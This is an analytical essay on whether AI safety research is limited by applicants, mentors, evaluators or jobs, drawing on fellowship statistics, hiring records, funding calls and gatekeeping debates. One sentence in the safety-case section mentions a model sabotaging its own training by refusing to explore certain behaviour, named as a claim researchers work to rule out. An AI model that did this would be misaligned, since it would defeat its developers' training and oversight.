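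Steiner replied that he had enough questions about the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to occupy about one person, but no time to test them himself. He couldn't have offered that person a long-term vision, but he thought a few spare ideas were enough to train someone. John accepted that many small teams could usefully try different approaches and that there was probably still room for more, but he worried about much larger sums of money. He argued that when funders can't tell good work from bad, researchers learn to produce whatever looks good to funders. Another reader thought a lack of money could have the same effect, since rejected applicants learn to imitate the projects that got funded.

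So Steiner and John largely agreed about what to do in 2021 and disagreed about what would happen with far more money, which the field now has. Other comments on the post count against John's view. One reader argued that confusion about a problem is a reason to have more people explore it in different directions, which they can do without a textbook or a supervisor. Another, from a university safety group, reported that the group had projects to hand out, but that these had waited for more than a year because it had no research engineers and too little computing power.

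### Many questions, few trusted researchers

Michael Aird wrote in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021) that effective altruism had a huge number of important open questions, and pointed to a directory that collected lists of them. He thought some were probably unimportant or already settled, but was fairly sure that a substantial fraction were neither. In his account, organisations and funders would pay for work on such questions if they could trust people to do it well without much training or vetting. He thought many newcomers could do the work, but that nobody had enough time to assess, train and manage them.

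Aird also explained why the lists hadn't done more good. They often didn't show how important each question was compared with the others, what sort of person should try it, how to break it down or where to start reading. Newcomers who worked alone therefore picked poor questions, spent a long time choosing one, or had no clear idea who would use the answer. He thought many senior people would gladly spend half an hour on a call or add comments to a shared list, which might fix some of this with little effort. Aird said he had not interviewed or surveyed anyone for the post.

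His description supports the other side, perhaps more than he intended. A newcomer can't yet work on a question that has no starting point, no known use and no indication of who could answer it. The movement had plenty of questions in 2021, but someone with experience still had to turn each one into a project.

Three years later, in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, Peter Wildeford (2024) drew on his experience of running a research organisation to list what one needs in order to grow. The first item was enough important work for one more researcher, and he noted that people "basically never report this as an actual constraint". The other seven were good strategy, available researchers, managers, operations staff, money, time for new people to settle in, and a culture that can withstand growth. He had run into each of these seven at some point, but never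 a lack of work.

This is useful evidence about existing organisations, but they are a biased sample, because people usually start a research organisation only after finding a problem to work on. Wildeford also counted the skill of choosing the right work separately, and said people often call this a need for "more disentanglement". A commenter, George Bridgwater, suspected that leaders never report a lack of work because exciting projects are easy to think of, while it is hard to prove that a project will achieve anything. He thought most research organisations should feel more held back by strategy than they do. Wildeford agreed completely and added that leaders often can't tell when strategy is holding them back, because they may not know their strategy is bad.

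### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Employers' hiring preferences are better evidence of whether they have work to hand out. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 interview study by MATS, sorts researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who make fast progress on a line of research and learn from each result. Connectors link theory with experiment and come up with new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but achieve more by managing people and projects or explaining the work. Its examples include Neel Nanda as an Iterator and Alex Turner as a Connector.

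| Who would employ or fund them | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run, which is evidence against a general shortage of problems. However, the backlog also included questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and the companies most wanted experienced Iterators, who could design experiments as well as run them. They were short of people to do the last step in breaking down a problem, which is turning a question into something a researcher can test.

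Hardly anyone wanted to hire Connectors who didn't have excellent track records. Most small organisations existed to pursue their founder's ideas and had little use for someone else's. Funders said they would rather see independent researchers contribute to a few promising directions than propose speculative new agendas. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be Connectors, and one interviewee complained that there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

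In 2024, then, employers had more agendas than people to work on them. It doesn't follow that the field had enough good agendas. An organisation with an agenda will advertise for people to carry it out even if the agenda is poor. Someone with a new agenda usually founds an organisation, so demand for new agendas doesn't appear in job adverts. Training programmes that supply what employers ask for will therefore strengthen existing agendas, whether or not those are the right ones. Academics, who are less committed to any one approach to AI, rated Connectors more highly than companies and small nonprofits did.

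In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. John Teichman, who did the interviews, told a reader that AI companies were now looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with extremely good research taste. MATS suggested that training someone to set an agenda might be worth more than training another person to work on an existing one.

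Connectors take longer to train, however. MATS found in 2024 that they improve mainly by debating their ideas with many busy experts, and that they may produce nothing useful for a long while. About 18 months after the 2024 interviews, Ryan Kidd drew a different practical conclusion, telling the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers offered the easiest gains for people trying to build up the field. Both opinions can be right, because Amplifiers are easier to train even if a good Connector is worth more.

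### Publishing problems for outsiders

Several organisations have published research problems to make it easier for others to start working on them. Anthropic's alignment researchers often met people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks but couldn't work out which research AI developers would find useful. In response, they published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which they compared to a tasting menu, but this didn't commit Anthropic to working on any of the directions.

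In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals in the 21 research areas on its list. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. People could apply with a 300-word outline, and even those who had "barely thought about" the topics were encouraged to do so. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how many grants it made, so outsiders can't tell whether the list drew in new researchers.

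UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers 11 areas, including cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability, and concentrates on areas the institute thought the safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by academic discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own. UK AISI says it gives much more detail on some areas, mostly because it and its collaborators had worked on them.

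UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, and 60 received grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards on 20 February 2026 and put the total available at £27 million. About 7.5% of applications succeeded, and the average grant would be roughly £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole sum.

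In 2021, John doubted that anyone could state the field's core problems clearly enough for this. The response shows that UK AISI at least described problems well enough for hundreds of outsiders to propose work on them, and for expert reviewers to find 60 proposals they wanted to fund. Nobody yet knows how much the results will help. The published figures don't show how many of the roughly 700 people who missed the shortlist misunderstood the problems, or how many had sound plans that UK AISI couldn't afford.

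At least some of the successful applicants were established researchers. The three projects that UK AISI chose to describe belong to a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, and their colleagues, and to two professors at Stanford. Bergemann and Morris study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to examine, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Researchers like these can turn a broad question into a project by themselves. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, poses the broad question of how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, which a specialist could turn into a research plan but most new graduates could not.

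*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* names the people best placed to work on each problem, something Aird found missing from earlier lists. For the question about unlearning, these are AI developers' own research and safety teams, specialists in AI safeguards, and safety engineers. It is useful for a newcomer to learn that the problem is probably meant for someone else, but this doesn't create a place for them.

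Mathematics comes closer to offering problems that a newcomer can take up alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents open problems as ways into the field, points to a larger collection, and advises readers to pick one in a familiar area and reduce it to the simplest interesting case. Mario Brčić's AI Safety Formalization Atlas collects relevant proofs written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, along with verdicts on submitted solutions. A newcomer's reputation hardly matters when a computer can check the answer, so such problems need much less vetting than a research plan. But Lean can't check whether a theorem matters for real AI systems, so someone who understands the field well has to judge that when choosing the problem.

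UK AISI's alignment team has also tried to organise its problems in much the way Kulveit proposed. It starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, and divides the main claim into smaller claims that each need evidence. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described how the team does this for debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. One of the smaller claims is that a model won't sabotage its own training by refusing to explore certain behaviour. Researchers can study that claim separately from the rest, through proofs or experiments. UK AISI thinks researchers can work on many such subproblems in parallel.

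A written safety case also makes bad divisions of a research problem easier to notice, because critics can look for a missing claim before anyone spends six months on the subproblems. That should make a sound division more likely, but only to the extent that the critics understand how advanced AI systems could fail.

Funding for outside researchers is less reliable than the supply of questions. The government said in February that a second round of the Alignment Project would follow, and UK AISI expected it to open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is another list of research questions tied to a call for proposals. Like UK AISI, Schmidt Sciences welcomes good ideas that don't match any of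 its questions.

### When AI agents do the defined work

A clear, separable and checkable problem suits an AI agent as well as it suits a newcomer. The agent can start without much background, work alone and test its own answer. So the first problems organisations hand to AI will probably be those that were easiest to hand to beginners. Publishing more of these problems may therefore create fewer openings for people than it would have in 2021.

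In the invented example, newcomers took six months over each problem, so 31 months of splitting led to 750 months of work. If AI agents needed a week for each, the same 125 problems would take about 29 months of agent time, and many agents could run at once. Splitting would then be the slowest step, so doubling the number of people who can define problems would nearly double the output, while doubling the number who can solve defined problems would add almost nothing.

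Agents could also make it less important to divide a question well. If a problem takes a week of computing instead of six months of someone's career, researchers can try all 125 and discard the useless answers, provided they can tell which ones are useless. Teichman reported a suggestion from the interviews that new agendas combined with automated experiments might speed up safety research. AI systems can also propose ways to divide a question, and may get much better at it. The speed of the change is therefore uncertain, but judging which answers matter looks harder to automate than producing them, because nobody has a test for importance that an agent could run.

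For now, the field therefore depends on a skill that is still hard to recognise. Flynn could identify people who had it only by their past work. In 2024, the most widely shared view among MATS's interviewees was that several experts need to talk with a potential Connector, usually over some weeks, to judge whether that person has the skill. Those experts are mostly the same senior researchers who are needed as mentors, so finding more people to define problems would take up more of their already scarce time.

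## What the hiring and fellowship numbers show

Shortages of able applicants, mentors and jobs should each show up differently in fellowship and hiring records. Programmes and employers have published a fair amount about how many people apply and how few get in, but almost nothing about what rejected applicants did next, which would be more useful.

### Fellowships in 2025 and 2026

MATS has released the most detail. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened out about a tenth of them and scored the rest, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of these applicants. MATS made offers to 126 and waitlisted the other 63.

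Other programmes publish less. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, takes about 25 people at a time (Pivotal, 2026). Its staff estimate its acceptance rate in a guide for hesitant applicants, *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* Anthropic gives only the number of people who have been through its fellowship.

| Programme | Applications | Places | Share accepted | Who counted |
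|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | About 100 | 4.3% or about 7% | MATS |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 1,296 completed | No figure | About 8% | An applicant, from hearsay |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | MATS |
| Pivotal | No figure | 38 in 2025 | About 3.5% | Pivotal, as an estimate |
| GovAI | No figure | 74 in 2025 | No figure | GovAI |
| Anthropic Fellows | No figure | Over 200 since early 2025 | No figure | Anthropic |

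The figures for completed applications come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The two rates for summer 2025 describe the same fellows, who were 4.3% of everyone who started an application and about 7% of those who finished one, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS. Counting unfinished applications can therefore make a programme look much more selective.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by Weronika Żurek, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, but gives no source for that number. It also reports acceptance rates below 3% and unfilled places in at least a few of the 15 to 20 programmes that train people for policy work. Both findings come from Żurek's own count, which she had not yet published, and she doesn't name the programmes or say how many places were unfilled.

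Empty places on a programme are good evidence that able applicants are scarce only if the admission standard is right. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, explained how places can go unfilled. If 15 of 100 applicants pass a fixed standard, the programme runs with 15 people even though it could have taken 25.

MATS had the opposite problem in summer 2026. Its waiting list was half as long as its list of offers, and everyone on it had impressed at least one mentor enough to be ranked. MATS had also been turning away most would-be mentors. So it could probably have found more fellows and mentors, at least by accepting slightly weaker ones, and its size depended partly on how many people it could pay, house and support.

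### Why a low acceptance rate proves little

Applying to several fellowships doesn't take much longer than applying to one. Pivotal estimates that its form takes two to four hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant called yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on applications to particular mentors, and getting no offer. But yeedrag recommended putting time into the general MATS form because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

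To illustrate the effect on the figures, suppose ten fellowships have 40 places each, 1,600 people want a place, and nobody takes more than one.

| | Five applications each | Ten applications each | Ten each, but only 350 people meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Places filled | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Places filled per application | 5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| People who get in somewhere | 25% | 25% | 22% |

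When everyone sends twice as many applications, the acceptance rate halves, but each applicant's chance of getting a place stays the same. In the last column, the programmes look more selective than ever but have 50 empty places. Żurek found this same combination, and the two are consistent.

The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how good the applicants are. If all 1,600 could do the work, the fellowships turn away three able people for each one they accept. If only 500 could, and the fellowships recognise them, the same acceptance rate means turning away one able person in five.

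People also reapply in later years, so adding up several years of rejections counts some of them more than once, including some who eventually got in. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have learned more or become better at filling in the form, or the weaker ones may have given up.

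Counts of graduates also include some people more than once. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 therefore probably overstates the number of individual people.

### Two employers' records

For the years before the fellowships grew, the best evidence comes from employers in the wider effective altruism movement. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts in February 2018 and hired five. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a forum post by agent18, gave more details of the round. Open Philanthropy had wanted five people. It saw more than a hundred very strong CVs, gave 17 people a trial, and thought several of those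 it rejected could excel there in future. It also described its ability to assess and use such people as weak.

This is unusually direct evidence that an employer had more good candidates than it could absorb. But the jobs were for generalists, and a funder with a hundred promising analysts to choose from might still have struggled to find someone able to lead a machine learning team.

The Centre for Effective Altruism published data on 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022, which drew an average of 54 applications each. Five were open invitations for jobs it wasn't actively trying to fill, and it hired nobody for those. It made seven hires for the other seven jobs, with two for one job and none for another. It first reported hiring 2.4% of applicants. A reader noticed that this left out the job it hadn't filled, and the Centre agreed that 1.85% was the more useful figure.

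The two also argued about whether the Centre was unusually selective. Technology companies in a comparison sample hired 4% of applicants for product manager jobs, while the Centre hired one of 52, or 2%. The reader thought offers were a better measure than hires. By that measure the gap was wider, because the companies made offers to about 8% of applicants and half of those candidates declined. A member of the Centre's staff replied that its latest product manager advert had reached outside job boards and drawn 113 applicants. One hire from that round would make the Centre look twice as selective, even though its standard hadn't changed.

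In the reader's figures, all seven people to whom the Centre offered a job accepted. Seven is a small number, but this is a better clue to whether candidates are scarce than the share of applicants accepted. It suggests they are not, because candidates in short supply usually have other offers and some of them say no.

By contrast, Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, filled only 17 of about 20 places in 2019 because nobody else met its standard. The next year it received more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places and expected to find more good founders than it could fund. Outreach evidently helped, so at least one programme had been short of able applicants.

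### Onions at ten rupees a kilo

Economists speak of a shortage at a given price. A reviewer of agent18's work gave the example of onions. There may be none for sale at 10 rupees a kilo, but traders will import them if the price rises enough. An employer who can't find staff should likewise raise pay, lower the requirements or train people. The reviewer asked whether well-published academics on modest salaries would refuse twice the money, or couldn't learn a slightly different field in a few years. The reviewer suggested that an organisation that couldn't afford to offer more was short of money.

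agent18 found no salary figures and couldn't run this test, so the analysis relied on hiring rounds. It concluded that organisations in the movement could generally hire the researchers they wanted.

Benjamin Todd had already answered an earlier version, which agent18 called a naive analysis. Todd thought organisations working on the long-term future, including AI safety, were most short of people, whereas several of agent18's examples worked on global health, where money was scarcer. He also said that little can be concluded from a large number of applicants, because the person hired may have been much better than the others and the employer may have wanted to hire more. Todd also counted jobs in government and universities, which hundreds of people could take without using any of the movement's money.

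agent18 accepted the point about applicant numbers but replied that Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and still reported more strong candidates than it could use. The government jobs also looked less plentiful on inspection. 80,000 Hours had mentioned a new Pentagon AI centre that was apparently looking to hire up to 200 people. agent18 searched LinkedIn and estimated that the centre had hired about 40 in two years, perhaps ten of them for policy work.

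Todd's distinction between causes was fair, but neither he nor agent18 cited a hiring round at an organisation doing technical AI safety research. agent18 had looked for information on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute and found none.

AI safety employers seem to have little need to raise pay for junior people today. Employers told MATS that they had become more selective. MATS offers fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals (MATS 2026), and in an earlier survey 30% of its alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Training has expanded, but philanthropists pay for most of it, so the growth reflects what funders believe about the shortage rather than what employers would pay to end it. Anthropic is an exception, since it trains fellows with its own money and staff.

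The test is less informative about why junior people are plentiful. Flat junior pay would fit a lack of mentors and a lack of jobs equally well, because managers with no time to supervise and organisations with no vacancies can't use another junior at any salary. Senior pay would be more informative, because if experienced managers and research leads are as scarce as employers say, their salaries should have risen faster than everyone else's. However, nobody seems to have published AI safety salaries over time.

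### Programmers without jobs and jobs without programmers

Jeff Kaufman's *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (January 2019) came out a few weeks before the post about 20 failed applications. It reported that the movement had many programmers who wanted to work directly on its causes, while programming jobs at its organisations stayed open for a long time. Kaufman hadn't expected both to be true. In a small email survey he ran, mostly of engineers, 30% of 40 people were interested in moving to more valuable work and another 40% were potentially interested. At the time, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others were advertising jobs.

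Kaufman offered ten guesses at the reason, including location, pay, experience, the risk of leaving a secure job with young children at home, and modesty about one's ability. He doubted that ability explained everything, because he knew engineers at Google who wanted to move, and Google is hard to get into. His last guess was that each job suited a given person in some ways but not others.

That last guess can explain a good deal without anyone making a mistake. If, among 100 interested programmers, 30 would live where the job is, 40 care about its cause and 50 would accept the pay, and these are independent, only six would take the job. If the employer would hire one in ten programmers, it will usually find nobody to hire among those six, and the other 94 will still say they can't find suitable work.

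Higher pay or remote work would help in such a market, as would more applicants if they differed from the existing ones. A lack of mentors would matter little. Kaufman's post suggests that a job can stay open for reasons unrelated to the total number of able people, though his survey was tiny and he presented his explanations as guesses.

### The argument with the job board's manager

When Nick challenged 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, gave a reason besides the lack of managers. He said applicants often have great credentials but lack the skills or AI safety knowledge the job requires. Nick answered that any employer with 300 good applicants picks whoever needs the least supervision. On this view, strict requirements result from having plenty of applicants, so they can't be evidence of a shortage.

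Nick is right that employers become pickier when they can. But Barnes could also be right if these jobs require knowledge that takes years to acquire, and neither gave data that would distinguish between the two explanations. Another reader was more concerned with the advertising, and compared the movement to a restaurant that promotes a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers, which would disappoint people who had crossed town for it, however good the dish was.

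Barnes also said that many useful jobs are outside effective altruist organisations, which have the fiercest competition. A reply to *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* had made a similar point the year before. At the time, 80,000 Hours listed 715 jobs, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, so the jobs couldn't all have hundreds of applicants from the movement. If each job had 200, that would be 143,000 applications, or 14 to 29 from every member, and most members aren't looking for work. The crowded adverts that people complain about are probably not typical of the whole board, although the calculation leaves out applicants from outside the movement.

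Someone else in the 2026 discussion thought that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. Statistics partly supports this. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 500 random applicants is on average 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 above it. But employers can't see ability directly. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the person they choose will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 500 applicants and 1.1 with 50. That is a real improvement, but at two hours each, the extra 450 people spend 900 hours applying, and nearly all of them get nothing in return.

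For some jobs the final choice is close to arbitrary. An employer commenting on *Thank you for your time*, a post about job seekers' experiences, described having one opening and three finalists who could all do the work.

### Where the fellows went

If jobs were the tightest limit, many fellows should finish their training and leave the field. The published figures suggest that most stay.

| Alumni of | Reported outcome | Basis |
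|---|---|---|
| MATS, before 2025 | 80% work in AI safety | MATS's own figures |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to AI safety or security | Recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% (58 of 83) | A donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | No published definition or method |
| Nine fellowships together | About 80% still work in AI safety | Clay's check of LinkedIn profiles |

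The LASR, Talos and BlueDot figures come from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety. Only two of the 17 said how many people had answered the survey behind their claims, and none had compared its fellows with the applicants it rejected. By then, donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes.

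Clay's figure is the only one in the table that doesn't come from a programme promoting itself, but he called it directional. He found only alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated to be a third to a half of the total, and he used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. People who leave the field have less reason to mention the fellowship. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni, and only half of the rest stayed in the field, the share of all alumni who stayed would be 62%.

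The high rates will be hard to maintain. If 2,250 people finish fellowships in 2026 and 11% go on to another one, as in Clay's sample, about 2,000 will remain. For 80% of them to work in AI safety, the field needs room for 1,600 people. A field of 3,000 that grows by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gave for researchers, adds only 750. Some fellows are students who won't want a job yet, and others will live on research grants or replace people who leave. But unless the field is growing much faster than 25% a year, the share who find a place will fall, and jobs will become a tighter limit than the figures for earlier fellows suggest.

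Even an accurate placement rate would not show that a fellowship had added anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a fellowship adds someone only if the fellow would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Alumni who would have joined MATS unpaid are among the people most likely to have found another way in. If the employer would have found an equally good candidate anyway, the fellowship has changed who holds the job without increasing the number of researchers.

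Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster. In its alumni survey, 10% said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Others argued that fellowships also save employers the work of assessing applicants they don't know. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was valuable and suggested measuring it by asking hiring managers. If the field is short of people who can evaluate applicants, saving them this work could be enough to justify a fellowship's cost.

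### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about four things that programmes and employers could record.

| Explanation | Pay | Vacancies | Fellowship places | Later careers of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few able applicants | Rises for the scarce skills | Stay open; employers advertise again | Some stay empty | Few do comparable work |
| Too few mentors | Rises for people who can supervise | Senior posts stay open, junior ones fill quickly | Full, with able people waiting | Many do well if they find supervision elsewhere |
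| Too few evaluators | Rises for recruiters and grantmakers | Hiring rounds take a long time | Some stay empty despite a backlog of applications | Unknown applicants do as well as accepted ones with good references |
| Too few jobs | Flat or falling for juniors | Few, and quickly filled | Full, but fellows leave the field afterwards | Many do well in other fields |
| Bad selection | No clear change | Stay open although able people applied | Some stay empty although able people applied | Those narrowly rejected do about as well as those accepted |

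More than one row can be true at once, and the first can be true of senior researchers while the fourth is true of graduates. Existing data fill in very little of the table. Pay figures are scattered, and no series tracks them over time. Job boards show how many posts are open, but nobody has published how long they stay open or how often employers readvertise them. Thomas-Walters has asked for these figures and for the number of applicants per hire in each kind of role. Żurek found almost no public information on hiring by policy organisations. Empty fellowship places are consistent with three of the five rows, so they would be much more informative if programmes said whether they had run out of good applicants or of time to look for them.

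MATS (2026) found in three successive cohorts that a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. The test may still help to screen out weak applicants, whom the mentors never rated, but ranking those who pass by their scores seems pointless. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

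The same MATS analysis warns against expecting too much from better selection. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, despite changes in how MATS reviewed applications, and the analysis attributes this limit more to the applicant pool than to the selection process. This seems to conflict with Kidd's 2025 statement that ratings had consistently increased, unless he was including earlier cohorts.

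The last column of the table would best distinguish between the explanations, but it is the only one with no data. Thomas-Walters proposed filling it in using the scores programmes already have for everyone who applied. They could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it by checking who was working in AI safety 18 months later. If the two groups did equally well, either the fellowship had added little for people near the cut-off or the rejected applicants had found something as good. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way.

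Some readers preferred a lottery among the best applicants, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. He also objected that results would take 6 to 18 months, when he expects AI to match humans within a few years. These objections don't apply to looking up the careers of people MATS has already rejected. A better objection came from ML4Good, where the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants near the cut-off provides no evidence about these top participants. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

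Small numbers are a more practical difficulty. With about 70% of each group working in the field, a study comparing 63 people on MATS's waiting list with 63 accepted fellows could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. Four cohorts of that size would lower that threshold to about 11 points. Several programmes would probably have to pool their records, and each would have to accept that the result might show its fellowship made little difference. ML4Good has said it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

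## Whether talk of bottlenecks excuses gatekeeping

A programme that followed up its rejected applicants might find that many of them could have done the work. Some applicants and outside critics believe this, and think the field's insiders benefit from the rejections. They argue that insiders decide who counts as a mentor, a competent evaluator or a suitable hire, and report a shortage because few people meet their standards. On this account, the shortage leaves nobody time to assess strangers, so insiders keep choosing people they know or have trained, and those people later set the standards.

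If this is right, insiders cause part of the shortage, and their appeals for more people give them a respectable reason not to change, even if nobody is being dishonest. But critics use "gatekeeping" for four separate faults: standards that only insiders can meet, hiring through friends, seeking prestige by rejecting people, and shutting out certain views and regions. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

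### Standards that only insiders can meet

It can be hard to tell whether a standard is circular, meaning that people can meet it only after the field has let them in. In an email that a rejected applicant posted under *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving listed what had helped candidates for its 2026 grantmaking jobs stand out: meaningful earlier exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field, promising project proposals, and good performance on a short assignment. The exposure standard is close to circular if it requires a job or a fellowship, but not if a course and a lot of reading are enough, since anyone can do those. One commenter thought employers should admit that they expect 1,000 hours in AI safety first, "preferably working with our friends".

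The circle is clearer for generalists, who run operations and programmes. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers often want them to know the field already. Newcomers mostly learn about it on fellowships, but these select for research skill, so a generalist's most promising way in is through personal connections. Would-be founders have a similar problem, because incubators and funders look for credibility that people usually earn as researchers.

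Some employers also seem to test for familiarity with the community. In 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described screening questions about which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government staff were too rigid for AI safety.

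JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at AI Safety Support, thought some people were capable "but unassessably so", because nothing they could put on a form would prove it. He was interviewed for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a 2021 collection. (The interviewer didn't choose people at random and avoided bothering very senior ones.) When Hepburn advertised a job, he spoke even to applicants he had rejected, and some of what he learned changed his ranking. One applicant had founded a group they had only said they belonged to, and another had assumed he would look them up online.

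Hepburn also pointed out that small differences grow. If a programme has 50 places, the person ranked 53rd is probably about as good as the person ranked 50th, but only the latter can list the programme on their next application. After two or three such rounds their records look very different, and an employer who prefers the one with the better record will think the choice was obvious.

However, effective altruist employers care less than most about conventional qualifications. The 2019 post *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA* urged them to take more chances on unproven people and gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute without having attended high school or college. A commenter thought the movement's organisations were already unusually open to such people and hired mostly on work experience. Someone replied that work experience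 is also a credential, and that many of the movement's members were too young to have much.

The AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for research, admits people only after they earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting good work on the more open site LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This standard is less circular than requiring a fellowship, since anyone can write a post, but it suits people who already write and argue the way the community does.

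### Hiring and funding through friends

Personal connections help applicants. Alex Altair, who had recently assessed applicants for a small research team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew, whereas he had to vet a random applicant. The article traces links of employment, funding and marriage between nonprofits, government institutes and Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder. Its sources said that people generally handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

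Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, said in the 2021 interviews that it was hard to get funding without a personal recommendation. He wanted to set up an alignment centre in the European Union, partly so that someone could assess people outside the American and British social circles. These people often couldn't simply move to Britain or the San Francisco area, because they needed visas.

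Relying on connections can be sensible for each employer but bad for the field. Suppose 500 people apply for similar jobs, and the 50 who know someone in the field are better on average, perhaps because they have had more help and information. Strangers also take about 5 to 10 hours longer to assess, which is what Oliver Habryka estimated for the Long-Term Future Fund.

| | Connected applicants | Strangers |
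|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 450 |
| Able to do the job well | 10 | 36 |
| Hours to assess each person | 2 | 9.5 |
| Hours of assessment per able person found | 10 | 119 |

An employer with little time will start with the connected applicants, because finding each good candidate among them takes less than a tenth as long. Yet 36 of the 46 able people are strangers. One organisation could assess all 450 and share the results. This would take 4,275 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, but no other employer would have to repeat it. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship worked similarly, with a single national assessment that every federal agency recognised. *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA* argued that altruistic donors should be happy to pay for training even when the trainee leaves for another charity, and the same reasoning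 applies to shared assessment.

Connections also affect where people look, and so what they report as scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said there were almost no pools of candidates outside the AI safety community with experience of fieldbuilding (attracting, training and connecting people). A reader called this astounding. The environmental movement has done this work for well over a century, and the Sierra Club has about four million members and a chapter in every American state. Weronika Żurek, who wrote the overview, agreed that these people exist but said that employers have no obvious place to find them. The reader suspected that people in the field were simply happy with the colleagues they had, and asked them, if so, not to claim that others don't exist.

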